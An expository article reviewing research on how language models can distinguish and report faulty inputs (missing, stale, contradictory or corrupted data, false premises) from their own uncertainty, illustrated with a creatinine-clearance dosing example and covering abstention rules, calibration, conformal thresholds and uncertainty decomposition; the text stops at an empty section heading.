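# Teaching language models to report faulty inputs as distinct from their own uncertainty

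## How a faulty input differs from faulty reasoning

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Its answers depend partly on what it learned in training and partly on its input, meaning everything it receives along with the question. The input can now include much more than the user's own words. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches relevant documents and adds them to the input for the model to use in its answer. In a tool call, the model sends a request to another program, such as a calculator or a hospital database, and reads the result.

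Any of this material can be wrong, and the answer may not show it. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave language models short American tax cases. In one case, Alice earned $39,212, she and her husband Bob filed separately, and she owed $6,621. When the researchers removed her income, GPT-5 mini declined to give a figure. When they kept her income but added a contradictory sentence saying that the couple filed jointly, the model still returned $6,621.

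An input fault is a defect in what a model receives. An input flag is a model's statement that a named part of its input is faulty, and a false flag is an input flag on sound input. The practical question is whether models can distinguish an input fault from their own ignorance or error and report which it is.

### Five kinds of fault, and two failures that are not faults

Input faults fall into five kinds:

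- Missing: the material lacks something that the answer depends on.
- Stale: the material was right once, but the world has moved on or may have.
- Inconsistent: two parts of the material cannot both be true.
- Corrupted: a value changed on its way to the model, through a typing error, a confusion of units or a damaged file.
- False premise: the question takes for granted something untrue, as in asking when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize.

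Other papers classify these cases a little differently. *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), covers false premises and outdated information but also questions whose answer nobody knows. *MMPCBench* (2026), a test for models that read both images and text, has a separate class for wording too defective to have one definite meaning. The categories also overlap in practice. For example, an old address beside a new one is both stale and inconsistent.

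Some faults in an input can't be detected from the text that remains. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution contract in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report any misuse of the Trademarks. The researchers asked whether this duty extends to a lookalike name that isn't in the exhibit. A model that sees only the reporting clause has no cue that the word has a narrower meaning than usual. The model they tested answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it.

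Even when the input is sound, a knowledge gap or a reasoning slip can produce the same wrong answer. In a knowledge gap, the model lacks a fact it should have known, such as a standard formula. In a reasoning slip, it has the material and the facts but uses them incorrectly, which includes misreading a sound document. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) traces errors in an earlier benchmark to three steps: extracting the numbers from the patient's notes, choosing the rule, and doing the arithmetic. Models often failed even when they had the right calculator.

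The distinction matters because the repairs differ. A slip can be fixed by redoing the work, and a knowledge gap by looking something up or using a better model. An input fault needs new material from outside, which more reasoning by the model cannot supply. Wu and Xiao demonstrate this with 761 questions built around an invented company vocabulary. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 70% without the definitions, 71% with definitions it wrote from prior knowledge, and 97% with the real ones.

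### One calculation that goes wrong in several ways

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level suggests weak kidneys. The Cockcroft-Gault formula turns one blood test into an estimate of clearance, in millilitres per minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

Age is in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The formula is an approximation with known weaknesses. Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny (2026), in *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care*, note that guidelines no longer recommend it for routine estimates, although drug labels still rely on it. In *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment*, the British medicines regulator (MHRA) advises prescribers to use it when setting doses for patients aged 75 and over.

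For a man of 80 who weighs 60 kg, the top line is 60 × 60 = 3,600. A creatinine of 1.0 gives a clearance of 3,600 / 72 = 50, and a creatinine of 2.0 gives 3,600 / 144 = 25. Suppose he needs the blood thinner enoxaparin. According to its US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), a standard hospital treatment for a clot in a deep vein is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, reduced to once a day for patients whose clearance is below 30. So this man gets 120 mg a day if his creatinine is below about 1.67, and 60 mg a day if it is above that.

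If the record has no creatinine value, the formula gives no result and the dose can't be determined. The ideal reply identifies creatinine as missing, asks for a test, and adds that the full dose is correct for values up to about 1.67 and the reduced dose above that. An easy mistake is to assume a normal value of 1.0, report a clearance of 50 and recommend the full dose. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, criticises a widely used medical benchmark for making the same kind of assumption by treating unrecorded findings as absent or normal. Of 584 real case reports that he examined, only 52% contained enough information to determine the patient's category on the score in question.

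A model need not flag a missing input that cannot change its conclusion. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, call a judgement determinable when every value that the missing items could take leads to the same conclusion. In the kidney case, the dose is settled if the lowest and highest clearances that the known facts allow are both at least 30 or both below 30. Otherwise it is open. Suppose the record omits the patient's sex. The formula, as written out in *Prevalence of low glomerular filtration rate, proteinuria and associated risk factors*, multiplies the clearance by 0.85 for women. With a creatinine of 1.0, the clearance is 50 for a man and 42.5 for a woman, so the model should give the full dose without flagging the omission. With a creatinine of 1.5, it is 33 for a man and 28 for a woman, so the dose depends on the patient's sex.

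The rule also applies to point scores. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) gives the example of a patient aged 80 with heart failure, who already has the two points that mark high stroke risk on a common scale, whatever the notes omit. Models often miss the distinction. The eight that Watanabe and colleagues tested in early 2026 recognised an open case between 11% and 64% of the time when asked only for a verdict.

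A creatinine of 1.0 from 14 months ago poses another problem, because the formula still produces a result. *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* calls for a kidney test at least once a year in patients on oral blood thinners. A stricter rule of thumb, in *Non-vitamin K antagonist oral anticoagulants in patients with an increased risk*, divides the clearance by 10 to get the interval in months. A clearance of 50 therefore requires a test every five months, which makes this one nine months overdue. Neither rule was written for enoxaparin, which is injected, but they give a fair idea of how quickly a creatinine result goes out of date. Ideally, the model reports the clearance of 50 with the date of the test, points out that the result is old, explains that the full dose holds only if creatinine has stayed at or below about 1.67, and requests a new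 test. Discarding the old value would also be a mistake, since it is still evidence. The model can do this only if the input includes the date.

Two laboratories may also disagree, one reporting 1.0 and the other 2.0 for the same week. These values give clearances of 50 and 25, which fall on opposite sides of the cutoff for the full dose. In a good reply, the model gives both values and both clearances, explains that the dose depends on which value is used, and asks for a repeat test. It does not average the values, because an average of 1.5 gives a clearance of 33 and therefore the full dose, based on a value that neither laboratory found.

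Suggesting where the conflict came from can also help. According to *Impact of creatinine measurement methods on eGFR and GFR category assignment*, the two common laboratory methods, enzymatic and Jaffe, normally give similar results, so a doubling needs further explanation. One possible cause is the painkiller metamizole. In *Interference of metamizole in the measurement of serum creatinine concentration*, adding it to blood serum lowered the enzymatic reading but did not change the Jaffe reading. If the laboratories had reported 1.0 and 1.2 instead, the clearances would be 50 and 42, and the disagreement would deserve a mention at most.

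In the last case, the record is sound, with one recent, undisputed creatinine of 2.0, but the model forgets to multiply 72 by it, divides 3,600 by 72, and reports a clearance of 50. The ideal reply gives the correct clearance of 25 and recommends reducing the dose. If the model doubts its working, it should redo the calculation or use a calculator tool. An input flag would be false and would delay the patient's treatment for an unnecessary blood test. A knowledge gap would look much the same from outside. A model that wrongly recalled the threshold for reducing the dose as 20 would compute 25 correctly and still recommend the full dose.

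All four cases can therefore end in the same sentence, "clearance is 50, no reduction needed", so a reader cannot tell from that sentence alone which case produced it.

A creatinine of 133 looks corrupted because it yields a clearance of about 0.4. The value is probably in micromoles per litre, the other common unit, in which 133 equals 1.5 mg/dL. But if a clerk typed 1.0 for 2.0, the record looks normal, and no reader could flag the error from the record alone. A request can also contain a false premise, as when a doctor asks for the full dose "since his clearance is above 30" but the creatinine on file is 2.0. The reply should correct the premise before discussing dosing.

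### Why "I am not sure" does not help

A vague hedge is safer than a confident 50, but it gives the doctor nothing to act on. Someone has to order a test in the first case, repeat one in the second, and find out why two laboratories differ in the third. An arithmetic slip requires no change to the record. "I am not sure" fits all four cases, so the doctor can't tell from it which step to take. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) argues on similar grounds that the model should name the gap, because a named gap can guide the next search in a RAG system, unlike a bare "insufficient".

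Researchers use several terms to describe what such a hedge conveys. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. Answerability is whether the question, with the material supplied, has a determinate answer. Answer confidence is a score for how likely the model's answer is to be right, which researchers take from its output probabilities or its own statement. Calibration is how closely those scores match the model's actual accuracy. About 80% of the answers that a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are right. A model could be well calibrated over a thousand patient records and never mention that creatinine was missing. For this reason, Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, objects to the usual practice of abstaining whenever one confidence score is low. This practice does not distinguish wrong answers to good questions from answers to questions that the model should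 not have attempted.

Researchers commonly measure how well a score separates two groups with the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. The score can come from what the model writes or from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to predict a property such as answerability.

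In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess never scores worse than an abstention. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sorts trained models' replies in a way that fits the kidney example, with one label for "unanswerable" because of missing information and another for all other abstentions.

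### SQuAD 2.0 and the unanswerable question

The standard test for questions that a model should decline dates from 2018. Before that, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), introduced in 2016, required systems to find the answer to a question in a given paragraph. The answer was always there, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text supported it. Earlier datasets contained some unanswerable questions, mostly because of noise, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021). Those that researchers generated by machine were easy to spot.

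For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had crowdworkers write 53,775 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying paragraphs. Workers wrote up to five questions per paragraph. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The Act is the plausible wrong answer to the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" On these unanswerable questions, a system scored 1 for abstaining and 0 for any other response.

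The best system scored 66.3 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. People scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. The same design had scored 85.8 on the old version. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible but incorrect answer used as bait.

Rajpurkar and colleagues made the new version the main benchmark on the SQuAD leaderboard, and a year later the survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) treated it as the representative dataset for unanswerable questions. Jain and Garimella were still using it in 2025. However, the dataset gives every unanswerable question the same label. "Who discovered Y. pestis?" accompanies a sentence that names the bacterium but not its discoverer, so the information is missing. "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?"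 accompanies a passage in which they came back and held the city, so the premise is false. A system can earn full marks on both by abstaining, without explaining why the question is unanswerable.

### Five views

Researchers disagree about what, if anything, should replace the bare abstention. Some think a single good confidence score is enough. Others want the causes of uncertainty reported separately, or take their standard from the statistics of missing data, where uncertainty should grow as more is missing. Still others think developers should train models to report faulty inputs, or should put the checks in ordinary code outside the model. These researchers disagree about whether models notice missing or false information, whether they can recognise stale and contradictory sources, whether a flag gives the true cause, and whether flags help the people who receive them.

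## The view that one confidence score is enough

Supporters of a single score argue that a doctor deciding whether to rely on a creatinine clearance of 50 calculated by a model needs only a good estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Anything that can make the answer wrong, from a missing creatinine value to an arithmetic error, lowers that chance, so a calibrated score already accounts for it.

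A single calibrated confidence score even accounts for faults that no reader could flag, such as a clerk's plausible typing error. If 2% of a hospital's records contain such an error and it changes the dose, the score would average no more than 98% across those records and the rest. This works only if the people calibrating the score check answers against the patients' true values, because checking against the records would count answers based on the clerk's errors as correct.

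Some evidence suggests that scores do respond to the input. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, their largest model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. The figure rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall before the question. On maths problems, correct hints produced higher scores than faulty ones, although the faulty hints partly misled the models.

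### When an answer is worth giving

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for turning a confidence score into a decision. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and d for an abstention, where d is between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right has an average penalty of 1 − p. Answering therefore has a lower average penalty than abstaining when 1 − p is less than d, or when p is greater than 1 − d.

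With d = 0.2, the system should answer only when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.9, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 loss from abstaining. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3, which is more. In the kidney case, d is the loss from a blood test and a delay, relative to the harm of a wrong dose. A hospital that considers a wrong dose 20 times as bad as the delay would set d at 0.05 and require 95% confidence.

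The score doesn't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Getting the score on the correct side of the threshold can still be hard. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that the probability is difficult to estimate with deep neural networks, such as language models.

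Two numbers describe how a threshold performs. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table below uses 100 invented questions, of which 40 have a score of 0.95, 20 have 0.85, 20 have 0.6 and 20 have 0.3. The scores are calibrated, so the model answers 38, 17, 12 and 6 of them correctly, respectively.

| Answer when the score is above | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk | Total cost if d = 0.2 |
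|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answer) | 100% | 27 | 27% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 13 | 16% | 17 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 5 | 8% | 13 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 2 | 5% | 14 |

Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more questions unanswered. The total cost is lowest at 0.8, as Chow's rule predicts. Real systems show the same trade-off. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a version of Llama 2 answered 84.4% of a set of trivia questions correctly. When it skipped the quarter it was least certain about, it answered 92.6% of the rest correctly.

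### Where the score comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The simplest confidence score is the product of these probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73. Because this lowers the scores of long answers, researchers often take an average per token instead. Wording can also lower the score, because a model that is certain of the answer may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

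Semantic entropy avoids the wording problem by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to the same question and group those that imply one another. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

In the simpler version of the method, p is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The full version also uses the token probabilities. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning.

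This method misses errors that a model makes every time. A model that always assumes a normal creatinine of 1.0 would report a clearance of 50 in all ten samples, and its semantic entropy would be zero. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, gave trivia questions to Qwen3 4B, a small model, and found that many answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy. A probe trained to predict correctness gave many of those wrong answers a higher risk, and combining the probe with entropy generally worked better than entropy alone. The combination is still a single score, so this result supports the one-score view, although training the probe requires examples with known answers.

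Another approach is to have the model evaluate its own answer. For P(True), Kadavath and colleagues have the model propose an answer, then show it the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true". It was more accurate when the prompt also included several other answers sampled from the model, and better calibrated when the prompt included worked examples.

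P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly before it has proposed an answer. This score rose from 18% to 78% in the rodeo example. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were right as the target. If 20 were right, the model learned to predict two-thirds. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task, so a score that works on one kind of question may fail on another.

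Some companies hide their models' token probabilities, but users can still ask the model to state its confidence. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and counted any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. They made half of their multiple-choice questions unanswerable by replacing the right option with a wrong one. GPT-4 Turbo abstained on about 33% of the unanswerable questions about South Indian classical music, with or without the ratings.

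### A threshold with a guarantee

If a score is badly calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 may allow far more errors than it appears to. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, set the threshold from results instead. They first choose a limit on the chance of a wrong answer, such as 5%. They then run the model on n questions with known answers and find the lowest threshold that satisfies

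(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 99 questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most four wrong answers, because (4 + 1) / 100 = 5%. The chance that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%. This holds even if the score is poor, but the system then has to abstain more often.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. In the table above, at the threshold of 0.8, the system answers 5% of all questions wrongly, but 8% of the answers it gives are wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose that 4% of a hospital's records lack a creatinine value and the model invents a clearance for every one. The system could still meet a 5% limit if it made almost no other errors.

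The new question must also come from the same source as the calibration questions. More precisely, it must be exchangeable with them, meaning that the order of the questions carries no information. If a broken laboratory link starts dropping creatinine values, the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds. This is a serious limitation for detecting input faults, because many of them begin with such a change.

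Limiting selective risk itself, the error rate among the answers given, can also fail. Phillips and colleagues tuned thresholds to a target for this rate, without the conformal correction. On biomedical questions, thresholds on the entropy scores of another small model, Ministral 8B, could not meet strict targets and still let the model answer a useful share of the questions. Some of its wrong answers were among its most confident, so a stricter threshold did not remove them.

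### Why models guess anyway

The usual benchmarks give developers little reason to build models that abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Guessing therefore raises a model's score, as it does under the similar scoring rule in reinforcement learning. Developers use these scores to compare models and training methods, so they end up favouring the ones that guess.

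As a remedy, the researchers would add a confidence target, t, to the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points. A target of 0.8 means a penalty of 4, which gives the same decisions as Chow's rule with d = 0.2.

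In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. Accuracy alone therefore favours o4-mini, despite its much higher error rate. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini guessed too and had the higher accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%.

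Four larger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more often as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 when the researchers added a simple outside check, having it answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. These tests, from February 2026, suggest that leading models at the time were too overconfident to decide for themselves when to answer.

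Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom state a confidence target. Their scoring also gives every "I don't know" zero points, even if the model adds "because the creatinine is missing." It therefore encourages models to abstain but not to report faulty inputs.

### Equal scores, different remedies

The main objection to a single score is that it doesn't show what to do after the model abstains. Suppose that two answers about kidney function each have a 40% chance of being right. One patient's record has no creatinine value. The other's is complete, but the model often makes arithmetic mistakes. Under Chow's rule, the model correctly withholds both answers, but the first patient needs a blood test, while the second needs only a calculator or a better model. Farquhar and colleagues similarly consider the word "hallucination" unhelpful when it lumps together arbitrary errors,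 errors learned from bad data and failures of reasoning.

One score also probably can't detect every kind of failure. Tomani and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.69 in the Llama 2 models trained on human feedback. Counting hedge words such as "perhaps" was barely better than guessing, at 0.53, but it identified about half of the questions that had no answer. Answer confidence can therefore miss an unanswerable question that another signal would detect.

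Defenders of the single score can reply that labeling the cause of an abstention is worthwhile only if somebody acts on the label. If a pharmacist rereads the whole record after every abstention, a label saves a few minutes at most. An automated system gains more, but how much depends on the mix of causes. Suppose the system can either fetch a missing record or call a better model, and exactly one of these steps will work. If the two causes are equally common, always fetching first takes 1.5 steps on average. A perfect label reduces this to 1, and a label that is right 80% of the time reduces it to 1.2. But if 95% of abstentions come from missing records, always fetching first takes only 1.05 steps on average, while following the 80% label still takes 1.2.

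The test in this reply is fair, but some cause labels will pass it. A label that saves the doctor from searching the record lowers d, the penalty for abstaining. If d falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the threshold for answering under Chow's rule rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A model with an 85% chance of being right should then abstain if it can name the missing value, but answer if it could only abstain without giving a reason.

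## The view that causes of uncertainty should be reported separately

Supporters of separate reporting think a model should report how much of its uncertainty comes from the input and how much from itself. Most of them use the distinction in statistics between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data or the question, and a better model would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model, and more training could reduce it.

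*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates uncertainty that comes from the input with the question "Who is the president of this country?" A model can't be sure of the answer, however much it knows about politics, because the question doesn't name the country. Uncertainty about 2 + 3, by contrast, can only come from the model.

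A low probability alone doesn't show whether a model has made a mistake or just had several suitable words to choose from. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, imagine a model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" and gives the last word a probability of 5%. That low probability is a warning, because the lake is in Sweden. But if the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gives "lakes" a probability of 5%, nothing is wrong, because "landscapes" or "cities" would have fitted equally well.

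In the kidney example, a missing creatinine value causes aleatoric uncertainty, and a forgotten dosing threshold causes epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the distinction to agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. It argues that agents should ask the user when a request is ambiguous, and search for documents or hand over the task when they lack a fact, though none of the agent systems it covers works that way yet.

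Knowing the cause of uncertainty can also improve a single uncertainty score. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", for which its dataset accepts both "anagram" and "dyslexia". A model that splits its probability between the two looks uncertain, but either answer counts as right. In the paper's tests on small open models, uncertainty scores predicted errors well when a question had one reading and only weakly when it had several.

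They measured this with the prediction-rejection ratio. It is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if the score ranks answers in the ideal order for discarding. Giving the error predictor information on whether a question was ambiguous raised the ratio by more than 0.10 for some scores.

### Answering several versions of the question

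Hou and colleagues' method, input clarification ensembling, estimates the two parts in four steps:

1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the input, such as one in which "this country" means the United States.
2. The model under test answers each version several times. Grouping the answers by meaning gives the share of each answer for that version.
3. Averaging these shares over the versions gives an overall distribution, and its entropy is the total uncertainty.
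4. The researchers split the total into disagreement between the versions and the average entropy within a version.

If pₖ is the distribution of answers to version k, and H is entropy, the split is

H(average of pₖ) = [H(average of pₖ) − average of H(pₖ)] + average of H(pₖ)

The part in square brackets is the disagreement, which the method attributes to the input. It is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification, or how much knowing the clarification reduces uncertainty about the answer on average. The last term is the uncertainty that remains after clarification, which the method attributes to the model. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

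Suppose the record of the 80-year-old who needs enoxaparin has no creatinine value. One clarified version puts it at 1.0 and the other at 2.0, and both are equally likely. A model that knows the dosing rule always answers "full dose" to the first and "reduced dose" to the second. Averaged over both versions, its answers are split 50/50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Its answers to each version have an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and all the uncertainty comes from the input.

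Suppose instead that the model doesn't know which clearance calls for a reduced dose, so it answers 50/50 to both versions. The average is still 50/50 and the total entropy is still 1 bit. But the entropy within each version is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0 and all the uncertainty comes from the model. Total entropy alone therefore can't be used to distinguish this case from the previous one.

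Most cases fall in between. If the model gives the full dose 90% of the time for the first version and 10% for the second, the total is again 1 bit, of which 0.53 comes from the input and 0.47 from the model.

The result depends heavily on the clarified versions. If the model that writes them uses only normal creatinine values, both versions lead to the full dose and the disagreement disappears. The method also has no obvious way to detect a stale or mistyped value, because a record that gives a creatinine of 1.0 leaves nothing to clarify. It suits missing details much better than the other kinds of input fault.

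The original tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they are now mainly of historical interest. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries, some of which have several readings, the disagreement term identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.72. Semantic entropy, which doesn't separate the causes, scored 0.55. The disagreement term's score rose to 0.90 when the dataset's own clarifications replaced the generated ones, so the weak point was writing the clarifications. On a second set, whose instructions the researchers had made plainly ambiguous, the disagreement term scored 0.81 with generated clarifications and 0.97 with the dataset's own, while semantic entropy scored 0.66.

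### When ignorance looks like ambiguity

Newer models have not clearly improved on this. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues ran the method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026). They again got 0.72 on AmbigQA, but only 0.56 on AMBROSIA, a set of requests that a model must turn into database queries.

They attribute this to the model's ignorance, which can lower or raise the ambiguity term. A model that knows the answer to only one reading may give it for every version, so the answers agree and the ambiguity is missed. A model may also answer two rewordings of the same reading differently, which creates disagreement where there is no ambiguity. When the researchers kept the clarifications fixed and switched to a smaller Claude model for the answers, the AUROC on AmbigQA fell by as much as 4.2 points, though a measure that depended only on the question should not have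 changed.

Nahum and colleagues therefore drop the answers, group the clarifications by meaning, and measure how widely the groups spread. Across three datasets, this raised the average AUROC slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

For input flags, though, the answers are worth obtaining. "What is the tallest building in the world?" has at least two readings, by highest occupied floor and by tip, but both may lead to the same building. Similarly, the kidney record omits the patient's sex, but the dose may be the same either way. A method that looks only at clarifications would count both inputs as ambiguous even when the answer doesn't change.

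### The objection that the two kinds are not distinct

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) rejects the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for models that talk to users. Its first objection is that the definitions conflict even in simple cases. Suppose a learner knows that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, but not which. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, which makes it as high as it can be here. Others define it by how many possibilities remain, which makes it almost zero. A third group bases it on how much similar training data the learner has seen, which this example doesn't specify.

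"Irreducible" is equally ambiguous. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, no amount of extra data removes the error. One school calls that error aleatoric because no straight line could fit better, while another calls it epistemic because a curve could.

Estimates of the two quantities also often rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests on image classifiers that found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Nahum and colleagues found lower correlations in language models, up to about 0.5, so clarification may separate the causes better than the older methods did, but not completely.

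For input faults, the most important argument is that conversation can change whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. When a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. Given only the text so far, the uncertainty is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But a chatbot can ask which country the user means, and the uncertainty is then epistemic because one reply would resolve it. Once the chatbot decides to stop asking, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again. Similarly, uncertainty from a missing creatinine value is aleatoric if the system can only read the record, and epistemic if it can also request a test.

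Kirchhof and colleagues follow the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that modellers use the labels only to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce. The formula above supports this, because the name of each term depends on what the researcher chose to vary. An older method, deep ensembles, uses nearly the same equation but gives one question to several trained models instead of giving several versions of the question to one model. In that method, disagreement between the models is labelled epistemic and their average entropy aleatoric, the reverse of Hou and colleagues' labels.

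This is a strong objection to the two labels, but it gives little reason to stop reporting causes separately, because a doctor still needs to know whether to order a test, whatever the uncertainty is called. Kirchhof and colleagues want models to explain in words which possibilities remain, why they can't decide between them, and what information would help. They also propose a category called underspecification uncertainty, for cases where the user left out information. They would keep the old terms for some purposes, such as choosing which examples to train on, if researchers define them each time.

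### Splitting by source instead

Several papers from 2026 follow this suggestion and separate uncertainty by its source. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has an agent write two numbers at each step, one for how incomplete the user's request is and one for its confidence in its next action. He removed a detail from half the tasks in a simulated household, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere", and supplied the full instruction if the agent asked.

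He scored the agents' questions with F1, which is high only if an agent asks in most of the incomplete tasks and rarely in the others. Across five models, the average was 0.68, 73% higher than with a single confidence score. Some of that gain may come from the prompt, which also told agents to ask whenever the first number reached 0.5. The method did worse in a simulated shop, where GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests. The extra reporting also slightly reduced the share of tasks that agents completed across all the tests, from 28.6% to 27.0%.

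*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a term for uncertainty about what the agent observes, which would include a faulty tool reply. It concedes that this term and the term for uncertainty about the user's first request are much harder to estimate than uncertainty about actions, because the system usually lacks full knowledge of the world.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, divide uncertainty into three sources: input ambiguity, knowledge gaps, and decoding randomness, which is the chance involved in how a model picks each token. They vary one source at a time and measure the semantic entropy of the answers. They test input ambiguity by asking the same question in five different wordings, knowledge gaps by asking it of five copies of the model fine-tuned with different random seeds, and decoding randomness by sampling five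 answers from one model.

They then tested how well each measure predicted wrong answers. On trivia questions with Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.71 for the input measure, 0.50 for knowledge and 0.73 for decoding. With the larger Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.76, 0.50 and 0.64. On school maths problems, no measure reached 0.60 with either model.

The knowledge measure therefore did no better than guessing on trivia, where gaps in knowledge should matter most, probably because five copies of one model share the same gaps and make the same mistakes. The input measure has a different weakness. It tests sensitivity to wording, but five wordings of the kidney question would all lack the creatinine value, and a model that always assumes 1.0 would give the same answer to each. Taparia and colleagues accept that their three parts overlap and don't add up to a total. That avoids the contradictions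 Kirchhof and colleagues describe, but there is not yet evidence that the measures pick out the causes they are named after.

### One question in three forms

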